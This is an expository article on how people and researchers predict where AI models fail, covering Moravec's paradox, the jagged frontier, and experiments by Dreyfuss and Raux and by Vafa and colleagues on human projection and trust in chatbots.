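# Anticipating where AI systems fail, and how people predict machine errors

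## What it means to predict where a machine will fail

Predicting where an AI system will fail means saying whether an answer will be right before anyone has checked it. People often do this, as when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe but takes a rash to a doctor, guessing that the chatbot would get the question about the rash wrong. People base these guesses on what they find hard themselves and on how well the system writes, and researchers have tested how accurate the guesses are. Other researchers have built methods to find or forecast a system's errors before they do harm. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which companies train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions. Many now also accept images.

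Two results from July 2026 show why it is hard to predict where a machine will fail. Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. If a quantity computed from the formulas, the Jacobian determinant, is nonzero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole. The new map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it is not reversible (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak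 and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program.

The same month, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested Claude Fable 5 on 85 picture puzzles. It solved 3. Three people, taking about half a minute per picture, averaged 96.1%. One kind of puzzle shows a tangle of ropes on driftwood and asks for the number of closed loops. All three people solved every puzzle of this kind, while none of six leading models solved any.

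Someone who knew only about the conjecture would probably have trusted the model with the rope puzzles. A user must decide whether to check an answer, and checking every answer would defeat the purpose of asking. Developers can do more if they know about the weakness. When Zhang and colleagues let Fable 5 write and run its own image-analysis code, it solved 43 of the 85 puzzles, though still none of the rope puzzles. A regulator has to decide whether a hospital may use such a model before it has hurt anybody. As Zhang and colleagues point out, radiologists and factory inspectors have to search whole images without missing anything, which is the skill that the counting puzzles test.

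### Terms

A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, as opposed to a single error. For example, in 2025 researchers at Apple reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on school arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant remarks, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis.

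A *blind spot*, or unknown unknown, is a class of inputs that a system gets wrong while it or its users are confident it is right. The same essay describes a neural network that classified skin lesions from photographs with high accuracy. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in pictures of malignant lesions but not benign ones. The people who trained it did not notice this at first, so benign lesions next to rulers were a blind spot.

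*Human difficulty* is how hard a task is for people, measured by the share who fail it or the share others expect to fail it. The rope puzzles have a human difficulty of zero, based on only three people. *Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. For example, a clerk photographs a shelf of 52 boxes, the model reports 40, and the clerk orders stock based on that count.

The remaining terms concern stated confidence. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance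 level and 1 is perfect. A model can have either property without the other. If it is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer, its calibration is perfect but its AUC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. If it is right half the time and states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one, its AUC is 1 but its calibration is very poor, because none of the answers it gives at 98% confidence are right.

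### How often, on which inputs, in what way

People who disagree about whether a system's failures are predictable may have different predictions in mind, such as how often the system fails, which inputs it fails on, or in what way it fails.

An example from China illustrates how often a system fails, on which inputs, and in what way. In November 2026, users there found that AI picture generators struggle to draw 13 eggs, and the topic reached the trending lists. In Li Nan's China National Radio report *AI Can't Draw 13 Eggs* (2026), Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences estimates that generators succeed on the first attempt 30–50% of the time when a prompt demands an exact number of more than ten similar objects. Wang also predicts that prompts for eggs scattered on a table will work better than prompts for eggs in a box, because 13 is a prime number and 13 eggs can't fill a neat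 rectangle. The failed pictures tend to show 12, 15 or 16 eggs, or eggs that run into one another.

A person can know how often a model fails without knowing where. On the picture puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, the best of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and the others solved between 2.4% and 8.2%. All six did badly, but they failed on different puzzles, and there was no puzzle that all six solved.

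Some rate predictions are fairly precise. If a task consists of *n* steps and a model gets each right with probability *p*, independently, it finishes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. On this assumption, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) estimates that the ratio has instead been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4. At that ratio, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours should complete 80% of those that take about three hours. Such predictions are useful for planning, but they don't identify which task or step will go wrong.

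What a user can do about a system's errors depends on how it fails. On the counting puzzles, the models undercounted, and by a larger proportion as the pictures got more crowded, so a user who knows this can at least treat a count as a lower estimate. On two tasks that asked for the differences between paired panels, GPT-5.5 at its three highest effort settings missed every real difference and raised no false alarms. It answered "none" almost every time, so that answer is no help in judging whether the panels differ. Mineault and colleagues describe a failure that is harder to notice. They asked several models for a web page for practising simple chess endgames, and the models most often failed by supplying invalid positions inside otherwise sophisticated software. A person who saw the working board and draggable pieces would be unlikely to think of checking whether the positions were legal.

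### Moravec's paradox

The best-known attempt at a general rule is Moravec's paradox, which comes from robotics and holds that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their machines. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec concluded that in an absolute sense “reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting”.

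Marvin Minsky worked on a block-building robot in the late 1960s. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of the 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he describes how much trouble even a plain rule caused, such as not reusing a block that is already part of the tower. He drew a lesson about people as well as robots: “we're least aware of what our minds do best.” Because we notice the mind's workings mainly when something in it starts to fail, Minsky warned against trusting offhand judgments about which of the things we do are simple. If that is right, how hard a task is for people is a poor gauge of how much machinery it needs.

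Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Nobody admires these skills because every human being has them. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it, but until recently we had no competitors to make that obvious.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, defends a revised version in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil argues that a skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction as well as being old, because basic communication is also old and computers pass information to each other far faster than people do. Erdil also argues that natural selection can have shaped only the brain's layout and its way of learning, because the genome is too small to specify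 the brain's connections. The human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes, while the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill about 100 terabytes. According to Erdil, the paradox surprises people because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the typical one, and long selection shrinks that gap. Walking looks easy, for example, because almost everyone does it about equally well.

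### The paradox as a forecasting rule

Moravec's paradox has a basic defect as a forecasting rule. It was an observation about a few research programmes, and nobody had tested it as a law. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them and ignore the many that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and those that seem hard for both, such as picking hit songs. Leaving out those two groups will produce a negative correlation among the remaining tasks, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

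Later events also fit Moravec's views poorly. Vision was one of his central examples of a hard problem, but around 2012 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, made machines dramatically better at recognizing objects. His 1991 essay had listed neural nets among the well-publicized fads of the 1980s. It also forecast that household robots would arrive between about 2000 and 2010, and that some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals.

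Erdil's version has done better so far. In December 2024 Erdil predicted that software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research would be among the first work AI took over, and that the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons would come later. The Jacobian counterexample came nineteen months afterwards. It counts against Narayanan's view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, though less than it might, because Narayanan had treated closed domains with quick and exact checking separately, and a proposed counterexample in algebra is very easy to check.

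Even a correct version of the paradox would be too coarse to help the user who wants a model to count things in a picture. "Perception is hard" covers a whole field, and results within it vary widely. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the best models beat people at judging whether an object fits into a container. Asked how many blocks of each colour an object contains, the best model was fully right 7.2% of the time, against 93.3% for people. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used photographs with mirrors and glass, where one cat may appear twice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered every question about a scene correctly in 3.38% of cases, while five people averaged 95.98%. Yet on a set of paired diagrams in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 160 out of 160 on the visual task. The uneven boundary between what AI does well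 and what it does badly, which does not follow human difficulty, is called the *jagged frontier*, a term made popular by an experiment with management consultants.

Narayanan's selection argument also applies to these tests. Zhang and colleagues designed their puzzles to require repeated looking, an ability they suspected models lacked, so a score of 3.5% doesn't indicate how well models do on everyday pictures. Narayanan would add that society can do without such predictions because new technology spreads slowly enough to leave time to adapt. That may hold for labour markets, but it is little help to someone who must decide now whether to believe a model's count.

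### Why learned systems are harder to anticipate

A patient reader can in principle find the weak spots of a hand-written program in advance. Moravec mentions a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Its rules contain nothing about bicycles, and anyone who reads them can see that. An LLM has no such rules to read. During training, another program repeatedly compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual one and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, to make the actual word more probable. GPT-3, by now an old model, had about 175 billion weights. Whatever rule the finished model follows is spread over those numbers. Nobody wrote that rule, just as no programmer wrote that a ruler means cancer, so nobody can find where it fails by reading it. Lessons about one model also don't carry over safely to the next.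 *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that simple tools for marking a picture let one mid-range model count fifty dots exactly, but left most of the others no better or worse. Anyone predicting an LLM's failures therefore has to study it from outside, through its behaviour, its training and the demands of its tasks.

Ten cases follow, and then a comparison of them. The first six concern people's predictions and trust, and the answers that mislead them. They cover how people judge ChatGPT by which mathematics problems humans find hard, how people generalize from one answer to another, and the photographs that people correctly expect to fool an image classifier. They also cover the easy questions that strong models still get wrong, how the length and wording of an explanation change confidence in an answer, and trust in an adviser that is always wrong. The last four are methods for predicting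 errors on simple codes from a model's training, searching for errors made with confidence, forecasting success from what a task demands, and estimating rare failures from small tests.

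## How people judge ChatGPT by which math problems humans find hard

The most obvious clue to whether a machine can do a task is how hard people find it, but the rope puzzles show that this clue can mislead. In *Human Learning about AI*, the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) measured how much people rely on it. They call this habit *human projection*, which means predicting an AI system's performance from features that predict human performance. They tested it in two experiments with school mathematics and one with a chatbot for parents.

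### The ability model

Judging people this way is sensible. A pupil who gets 7 × 8 wrong probably hasn't mastered calculus, but one who fails a calculus problem may still be good at arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux formalize this reasoning as the *ability model*, which follows the statistics behind standardized tests. It gives every agent, human or machine, a single level of ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. As tasks get harder, a weak agent's success rate also shrinks by a larger proportion than a strong agent's. Success on a harder task is therefore stronger evidence of high ability, and failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability.

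Suppose a strong agent solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, a weak agent solves 70% and 20%, and an observer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be either. If the agent fails an easy task, the chance that it is strong falls to 5/(5 + 30), or 14%, because strong agents fail 5% of easy tasks and weak agents fail 30%. If it fails a hard task instead, the chance falls to 40/(40 + 80), or 33%. The table also includes success on an easy task and on a hard one. For each result, it gives the probability the observer should then assign to the agent solving another hard task, which was 40% at the start.

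| Result | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Failed an easy task | 14% | 26% |
| Failed a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Solved an easy task | 58% | 43% |
| Solved a hard task | 75% | 50% |

(The inequality that Dreyfuss and Raux print for failures runs the wrong way for this result. The argument needs the ratio of the strong agent's failure rate to the weak agent's to rise with difficulty, as it does here, from 1/6 to 1/2, and as it does in the usual formulas of test theory.)

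A machine's success might not depend at all on how hard people find a task. Suppose a good machine of this kind solves 90% of all tasks, a poor one solves 60%, and the two are equally likely beforehand. After one failure, the chance that the machine is good is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, whether people find the task easy or hard. An observer who knew how the machine worked would therefore draw the same conclusion from either failure, while one who projects human difficulty onto the machine would be much more alarmed by a failure on the easy task.

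Projection can also be partial. In the formal version, the difficulty a person perceives for the AI is λ times the human difficulty plus (1 − λ) times the AI's real difficulty, with λ between 0 and 1. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this by assuming that a person starts with human difficulty as a best guess and corrects it using what they know about the machine. The less reliable that knowledge is, the closer λ is to 1.

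The separate assumption of a single ability has some independent support. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although its actual accuracy differed from task to task.

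### Right about the rate, wrong about the problems

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test for fourth grade, eighth grade and high school. They measured how hard the problems were for people by giving them to adults recruited on Prolific. In August 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 each problem once. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. People got about 95% right on the easiest tenth of the problems and 21% on the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT got roughly a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty. Many of the problems were not available online, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain ChatGPT's score.

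The researchers then asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen test-taker had done, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done. Each participant solved ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that the test-taker or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Participants received a small payment for accuracy. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

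For every 10-point increase in difficulty, people lowered their predictions by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was almost exactly right, but they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux think the slope is gentler for ChatGPT partly because people believe machines are better at mathematics than humans are, and difficulty matters less for a more capable agent. The gentler slope therefore may not mean that people project only halfway. To check this explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Those participants' predictions about other people fell by 3.5 points per 10 points of difficulty, close to the figure for ChatGPT.

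Participants' predictions about ChatGPT were nearly useless for picking out its errors. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, a prediction 10 points higher went with 5.8 points more actual success for people, but only 0.6 points more for ChatGPT. Predictions also explained 39% of the variation in human results and only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This second comparison is less fair, because the human result was the share of people who solved a problem, while ChatGPT's was a single right or wrong answer, which is far noisier.

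Participants' predictions would have been more accurate for Google's Bard. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran the 414 problems through Bard, and its accuracy dropped by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, roughly the slope that participants expected of ChatGPT. People who project assume that a machine's errors follow human difficulty, which was about right for Bard on these problems but wrong for ChatGPT.

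The researchers also tested how people learn from a single result. Participants made a prediction about one of the hardest problems, saw how the person or ChatGPT had done on a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and then predicted again. In line with the ability model, success on a hard problem raised expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one.

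These effects differed a good deal in size, however. The regression estimates imply that ChatGPT's success on a hard problem raised people's predictions about 13 points more than success on an easy one, whereas failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. For human test-takers, the differences were about 16 and 11 points. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is partly because people also judge by resemblance. The problem they had to predict was hard, so failure on another hard problem counted for more than the ability model alone implies.

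### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that experience may not correct the wrong predictions of someone who projects. A firm, for example, might have easy tasks and hard tasks, and be able to give each kind to people or to an AI system. It knows how good people are, but it learns about the AI only by using it. If the firm tries the AI on the hard tasks and the AI beats people, the ability model implies that the AI is better at everything, so the firm gives it the easy tasks as well. If the AI does worse than people on the tasks it is given, the firm concludes that it is less able and stops using it altogether.

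Using the AI for only one kind of task is therefore never stable for a firm that projects fully, even when it is the most profitable choice. Dreyfuss and Raux prove this using Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the firm's choice is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the one that best fits the results of that choice. Not using the AI is always an equilibrium, because a firm that never tries it never sees evidence against its pessimism. In an extension where the technology improves over time, firms adopt it too late and then use it for too many tasks.

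To test this, the researchers had people decide 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI. Half of the problems were "blue", which people solve 78% of the time, and half were "green", which people solve 23% of the time. The AI's success rate was 66% on both. After each decision, participants saw whether their pick succeeded and earned three cents if it did. At the end, they chose who would do ten more problems of each colour, for a larger reward. The best choice was people for blue and the AI for green, with 14.4 expected successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving the AI everything and 10.1 for giving people everything.

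In one group, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared letter by letter as if someone were typing. The other group saw a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to humans. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that the human-like version would make people project more. Of the 59 people who met Morgan, 34% gave the AI everything at the end, compared with 15% of the 58 who met the black box. The best choice was more common with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%).

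The groups differed as the theory predicts, but people overall were far from projecting fully. Someone who projected fully would never settle on using the AI for only one colour, yet more than half of each group did. The people who met Morgan also learned a good deal. At first they expected it to solve 89% of blue problems and 79% of green ones. After 60 rounds they expected 71% and 70%, so on average they no longer thought it did worse where people do worse. Their remaining mistakes were largely about humans. They estimated human success at 72% on blue problems, barely above the 71% they expected from the AI, and at 48% on green ones, twice the real rate. Given those beliefs, letting the AI do everything was a small error.

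Dreyfuss and Raux had first run the experiment with 309 people. Fewer participants gave everything to the black box than to Morgan, but they did not make the best choice more often with the black box. Many had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the labels "grade school" and "high school". The evidence that a plainer presentation improves decisions thus comes from 117 people and a design that the researchers changed after seeing their first results.

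The black box may have reduced projection, or it may just have made people warier. People who met it started with lower expectations, 75% for blue problems and 63% for green, but the gap in full adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations. They also found that people who thought highly of Morgan on blue problems tended to think highly of it on green ones, even after 60 rounds, while for the black box this link had almost disappeared. That fits their account, in which people are more likely to assume that a human-like system has one general ability. Presentation can change what people take a model to be. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people's ratings of LLMs on 40 mental capacities depended on whether they had seen messages that portrayed the models as companions.

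### Mistakes that no parent would make

Besides difficulty, people might project how similar two texts seem. If someone asks a librarian for a book on car seats and gets one on baby food, the mistake is strange enough to cast doubt on the librarian's other recommendations. The same mistake by Dewey, the chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, is much weaker evidence about its other answers. Dewey compares each question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the closest match's answer, which the site's staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question, and it measures closeness differently from a person.

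Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real exchanges for pairs in which two users asked the same question in different words and both got useless answers. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to make the same misunderstanding. In one pair, both users asked about the best car seat to buy. One got advice about brands of baby food, and the other about where in the car to install the seat. The researchers kept five pairs whose answers had the same median usefulness rating but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding seemed.

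They then showed 905 parents and prospective parents three good answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. Of these participants, 451 saw the more reasonable useless answer from each pair, and 454 saw the less reasonable one. Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but the group that saw the less reasonable answers lowered its estimate of the share of questions Dewey gets right by 80% more than the other group did, and its trust fell by 75% more. After the first failure, its estimate of Dewey's accuracy was about 14 points lower than the other group's.

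At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot, Dewey, or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) asked Dewey a question. Because so few people did, the figures for later use are much weaker evidence than the figures for trust.

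The two answers in each pair had the same median usefulness rating, but the unreasonable answer had the lower average in all five pairs. The differences were small, and with only about 26 raters per answer, none was statistically significant. Still, some of the lost trust may have been a fair response to slightly worse answers. This is unlikely to explain most of the loss, because the effect hardly changed when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for rated usefulness.

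If it does not, at least one of the groups misjudged Dewey, because both saw the same number of good and bad answers from the same chatbot and gave very different estimates of its accuracy. Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, which suggests that the people who gave up on it because of the baby food misjudged it.

### A study that found no penalty for easy errors

Earlier work is consistent with Dreyfuss and Raux's findings. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted shoppers' sentences by whether they were about a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on sentences that were easy for people to sort, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible ones. People judged a classifier less accurate the easier the sentences it got wrong.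 However, they may not have noticed the mistakes on impossible sentences, since nobody can tell whether "I am going to buy a new cheap one" is about a laptop or a jacket, so the result need not be due to projection.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern with generative AI but did not. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams of connected boxes from written descriptions. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the descriptions themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do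 best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth, so someone who expects it to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams, who averaged 23 cents, and people who had seen it fail on hard ones, who averaged 25.

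To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two things that the idea of a jagged frontier combines. *Alignment* is how well the pattern of a tool's successes and failures matches what the user expected. *Clarity* is how sure the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. A pocket calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it multiplies large numbers instantly and can do little else, but people know this and rely on it without hesitation. Alignment helps people reach clarity sooner because they need fewer examples, but they can also reach clarity without alignment if the pattern is easy to see.

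In the diagram experiment, the pattern of errors was clear. The ten examples ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse, and all the failures came at one end. It is odd for a tool to fail on the simplest diagrams, but a user can learn that rule quickly. ChatGPT, by contrast, missed about one math problem in five at every level of difficulty, so users couldn't predict its mistakes from how hard a problem was. Gans (2026) similarly argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if people can't infer where it is reliable. Anthis and colleagues propose testing their explanation by tying errors to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by scattering them at random. Until someone does so, the clarity of the pattern is only a plausible explanation.

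The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Anthis and colleagues varied only failures, for which Dreyfuss and Raux had found the smaller effect, a change of about 5 percentage points in expected success after one result. With a reward of 50 cents, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect differences of about 5 cents, and they measured a difference of one or two cents, with a standard error of about one cent. An effect as large as the earlier one could easily have existed without reaching statistical significance.

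Bids were also an imprecise measure of what participants had learned. The tool's success rate was 90% for participants who saw one failure and 50% for those who saw five. In theory, that difference was worth 20 cents, but the average bid was only 6 cents lower. Participants may have revised their opinions too little, as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where people revised theirs about half as much as the evidence justified. Their bids also depended on how well they thought they could describe a diagram. The new diagrams ranged from easy to hard, so a participant who had learned the odd pattern perfectly might have bid less for the easy ones and more for the hard ones, with no change in the average.

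"Easy" and "hard" also meant different things in the two studies. The diagrams shown to participants in the first phase had three to seven boxes, and an adult could draw any of them. The math problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used to reveal a failure ranged from ones that 9% of people got wrong to ones that 77% got wrong. A failure to draw three boxes in a row is more shocking than a failure to draw seven, but the difference is smaller than that between a failure at fourth-grade arithmetic and one at high-school algebra.

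Two of Anthis and colleagues' other results do give some evidence of projection. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be to them before and after the task, and their ratings fell more after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones (p = 0.036, one-sided test). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five failures also bid significantly less if the failures were on easy diagrams rather than hard ones. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that people who know least about AI are the most likely to project.

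### What outlasts ChatGPT 3.5

ChatGPT 3.5 was superseded long ago, and its results on these problems don't show how current models would do. GPT-4 already solved nearly all of the 414 problems when Dreyfuss and Raux tried it. Separate evidence addresses whether the errors of current models follow human difficulty.

The findings about people do not depend on how good ChatGPT was. Participants lowered their predictions for problems they found hard, and were more impressed by success on a hard problem than on an easy one, before they could know whether either habit would work. The Dewey experiment did not involve ChatGPT 3.5, and its result should hold for any system whose mistakes look bizarre to its users. The effect of a human-like presentation is less certain because the samples were small and the benefit for decisions appeared only in the second one.

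People may have changed as well. When Dreyfuss and Raux collected the predictions in late 2023, only about a quarter of the participants who judged ChatGPT had ever used AI. If Anthis and colleagues' subgroup result is right, people who have since become familiar with AI should project less. No one has tested this directly by repeating the mathematics experiment with such users and a current model.

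Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A person who knows nothing about how a system was trained has little basis for predicting its performance except how people would do. Learning its strengths one task at a time would be more accurate in the end, but could take so long that the person misses out on a useful tool. How far projection misleads depends on the system. Someone who applied it to Bard would have been about right. With ChatGPT 3.5, the same person would have been most confident about the problems that are easiest for people, and it got about a fifth of those wrong.

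## How people generalize from one answer to another

Someone who sees a chatbot get a chemistry question wrong may stop trusting it with questions about metabolism, but seeing it answer a question about a sitcom probably won't change their opinion of its arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these inferences the *human generalization function*. Its inputs are a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and its output is how likely a person then thinks the model is to answer the second question correctly. Human projection is one theory of what this rule looks like. Vafa and colleagues instead measured the rule from thousands of judgments, without assuming what people base it on, and compared it with the errors of real models.

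### Why a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually score a model on a fixed set of questions. Let p(x) be the share of question x in that set, and let t(x, f) be 1 if model *f* answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's performance is then

Σ p(x) · t(x, f).

People who use a model choose what to ask it, and they mostly ask what they expect it to get right. Let h(x | f) be the share of question x among the questions people hand over to model *f*. Its performance under human deployment is

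Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f).

The weights in the second sum depend on the model, so a model that answers more questions correctly can score lower if its successes lead people to give it questions it gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user soon notices that the first model is good only for arithmetic and asks it nothing else, so all the answers are right. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do mathematics, and asks it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, two thirds of the answers are right. On a fixed test with equal numbers of each kind, the second model would score two thirds and the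 first one third.

For any two models where the better one correctly answers every question the weaker one does and more, some pattern of use will make the weaker one look better, provided that the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. People could ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof doesn't show that this reversal is likely, because it lets people choose questions in any way, however perverse.

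Whether the user in the example is worse off also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With ten questions of each kind, the user gets ten right answers from the first model and does the other twenty problems alone. The second model gives twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. Switching to it adds ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which leaves the user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

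The argument assumes that people decide what work to give a model based on what they believe about it. Biswas and colleagues found good support for this in an experiment with three everyday tasks. People's decisions to accept the AI's output depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was, and less on how confident they were in themselves.

### Which answers change people's minds

To measure the human generalization function, Vafa and colleagues showed people on Prolific a question and asked how likely an LLM was to answer it correctly. They then showed how an LLM had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They did not name the LLM, so people could not draw on what they knew about a particular product. The questions came from two standard test collections: the 57 subjects of MMLU, which range from school mathematics to law, and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set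 chosen because it was difficult for LLMs.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate, which makes sense because most such pairs have little to do with each other. Because random pairs were an inefficient way to collect data, the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used mostly those pairs in the next stage. The seven stages and a final test set gave 18,972 examples.

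People were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. On 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted that the average chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, in line with the survey responses it was trained on. In one pair, a correct answer to a simple question about colour did little to raise expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them somewhat. The ability model also predicts this. Other people had stranger theories. One expected the model to do badly on a pair of questions because anyone could look up both answers online.

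BERT predicted whether people would change their estimates with an AUC of 0.81. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. So people generalize in a fairly regular way that depends on more than the subject of the question. GPT-4 reached only 0.64, but it had just ten examples to learn from, far fewer than BERT.

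The 0.81 figure is probably too high for ordinary pairs of questions. Two thirds of the 492 test pairs came from the 1% that the survey's selection model ranked most likely to change people's minds, and the rest came from the 1% it ranked least likely. The test included no pairs from the middle of the ranking, which should be the hardest to predict.

### Did GPT-4 really come last?

The paper is best known for claiming that more capable models can do worse when mistakes carry a high penalty. To test this, Vafa and colleagues compared eight LLMs with the beliefs people would form about them. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one carries a penalty of α. Giving the model a question is then worthwhile if *b*, the probability the user assigns to a right answer, is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

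For each pair of questions, a model scores *b* if it answers the second question correctly and α(1 − *b*) if it doesn't. Vafa and colleagues averaged these scores over 500 random pairs and divided by the maximum possible, so a result of 1 would mean that people fully trusted every right answer and fully distrusted every wrong one. The results for four of the eight models are below.

| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
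|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

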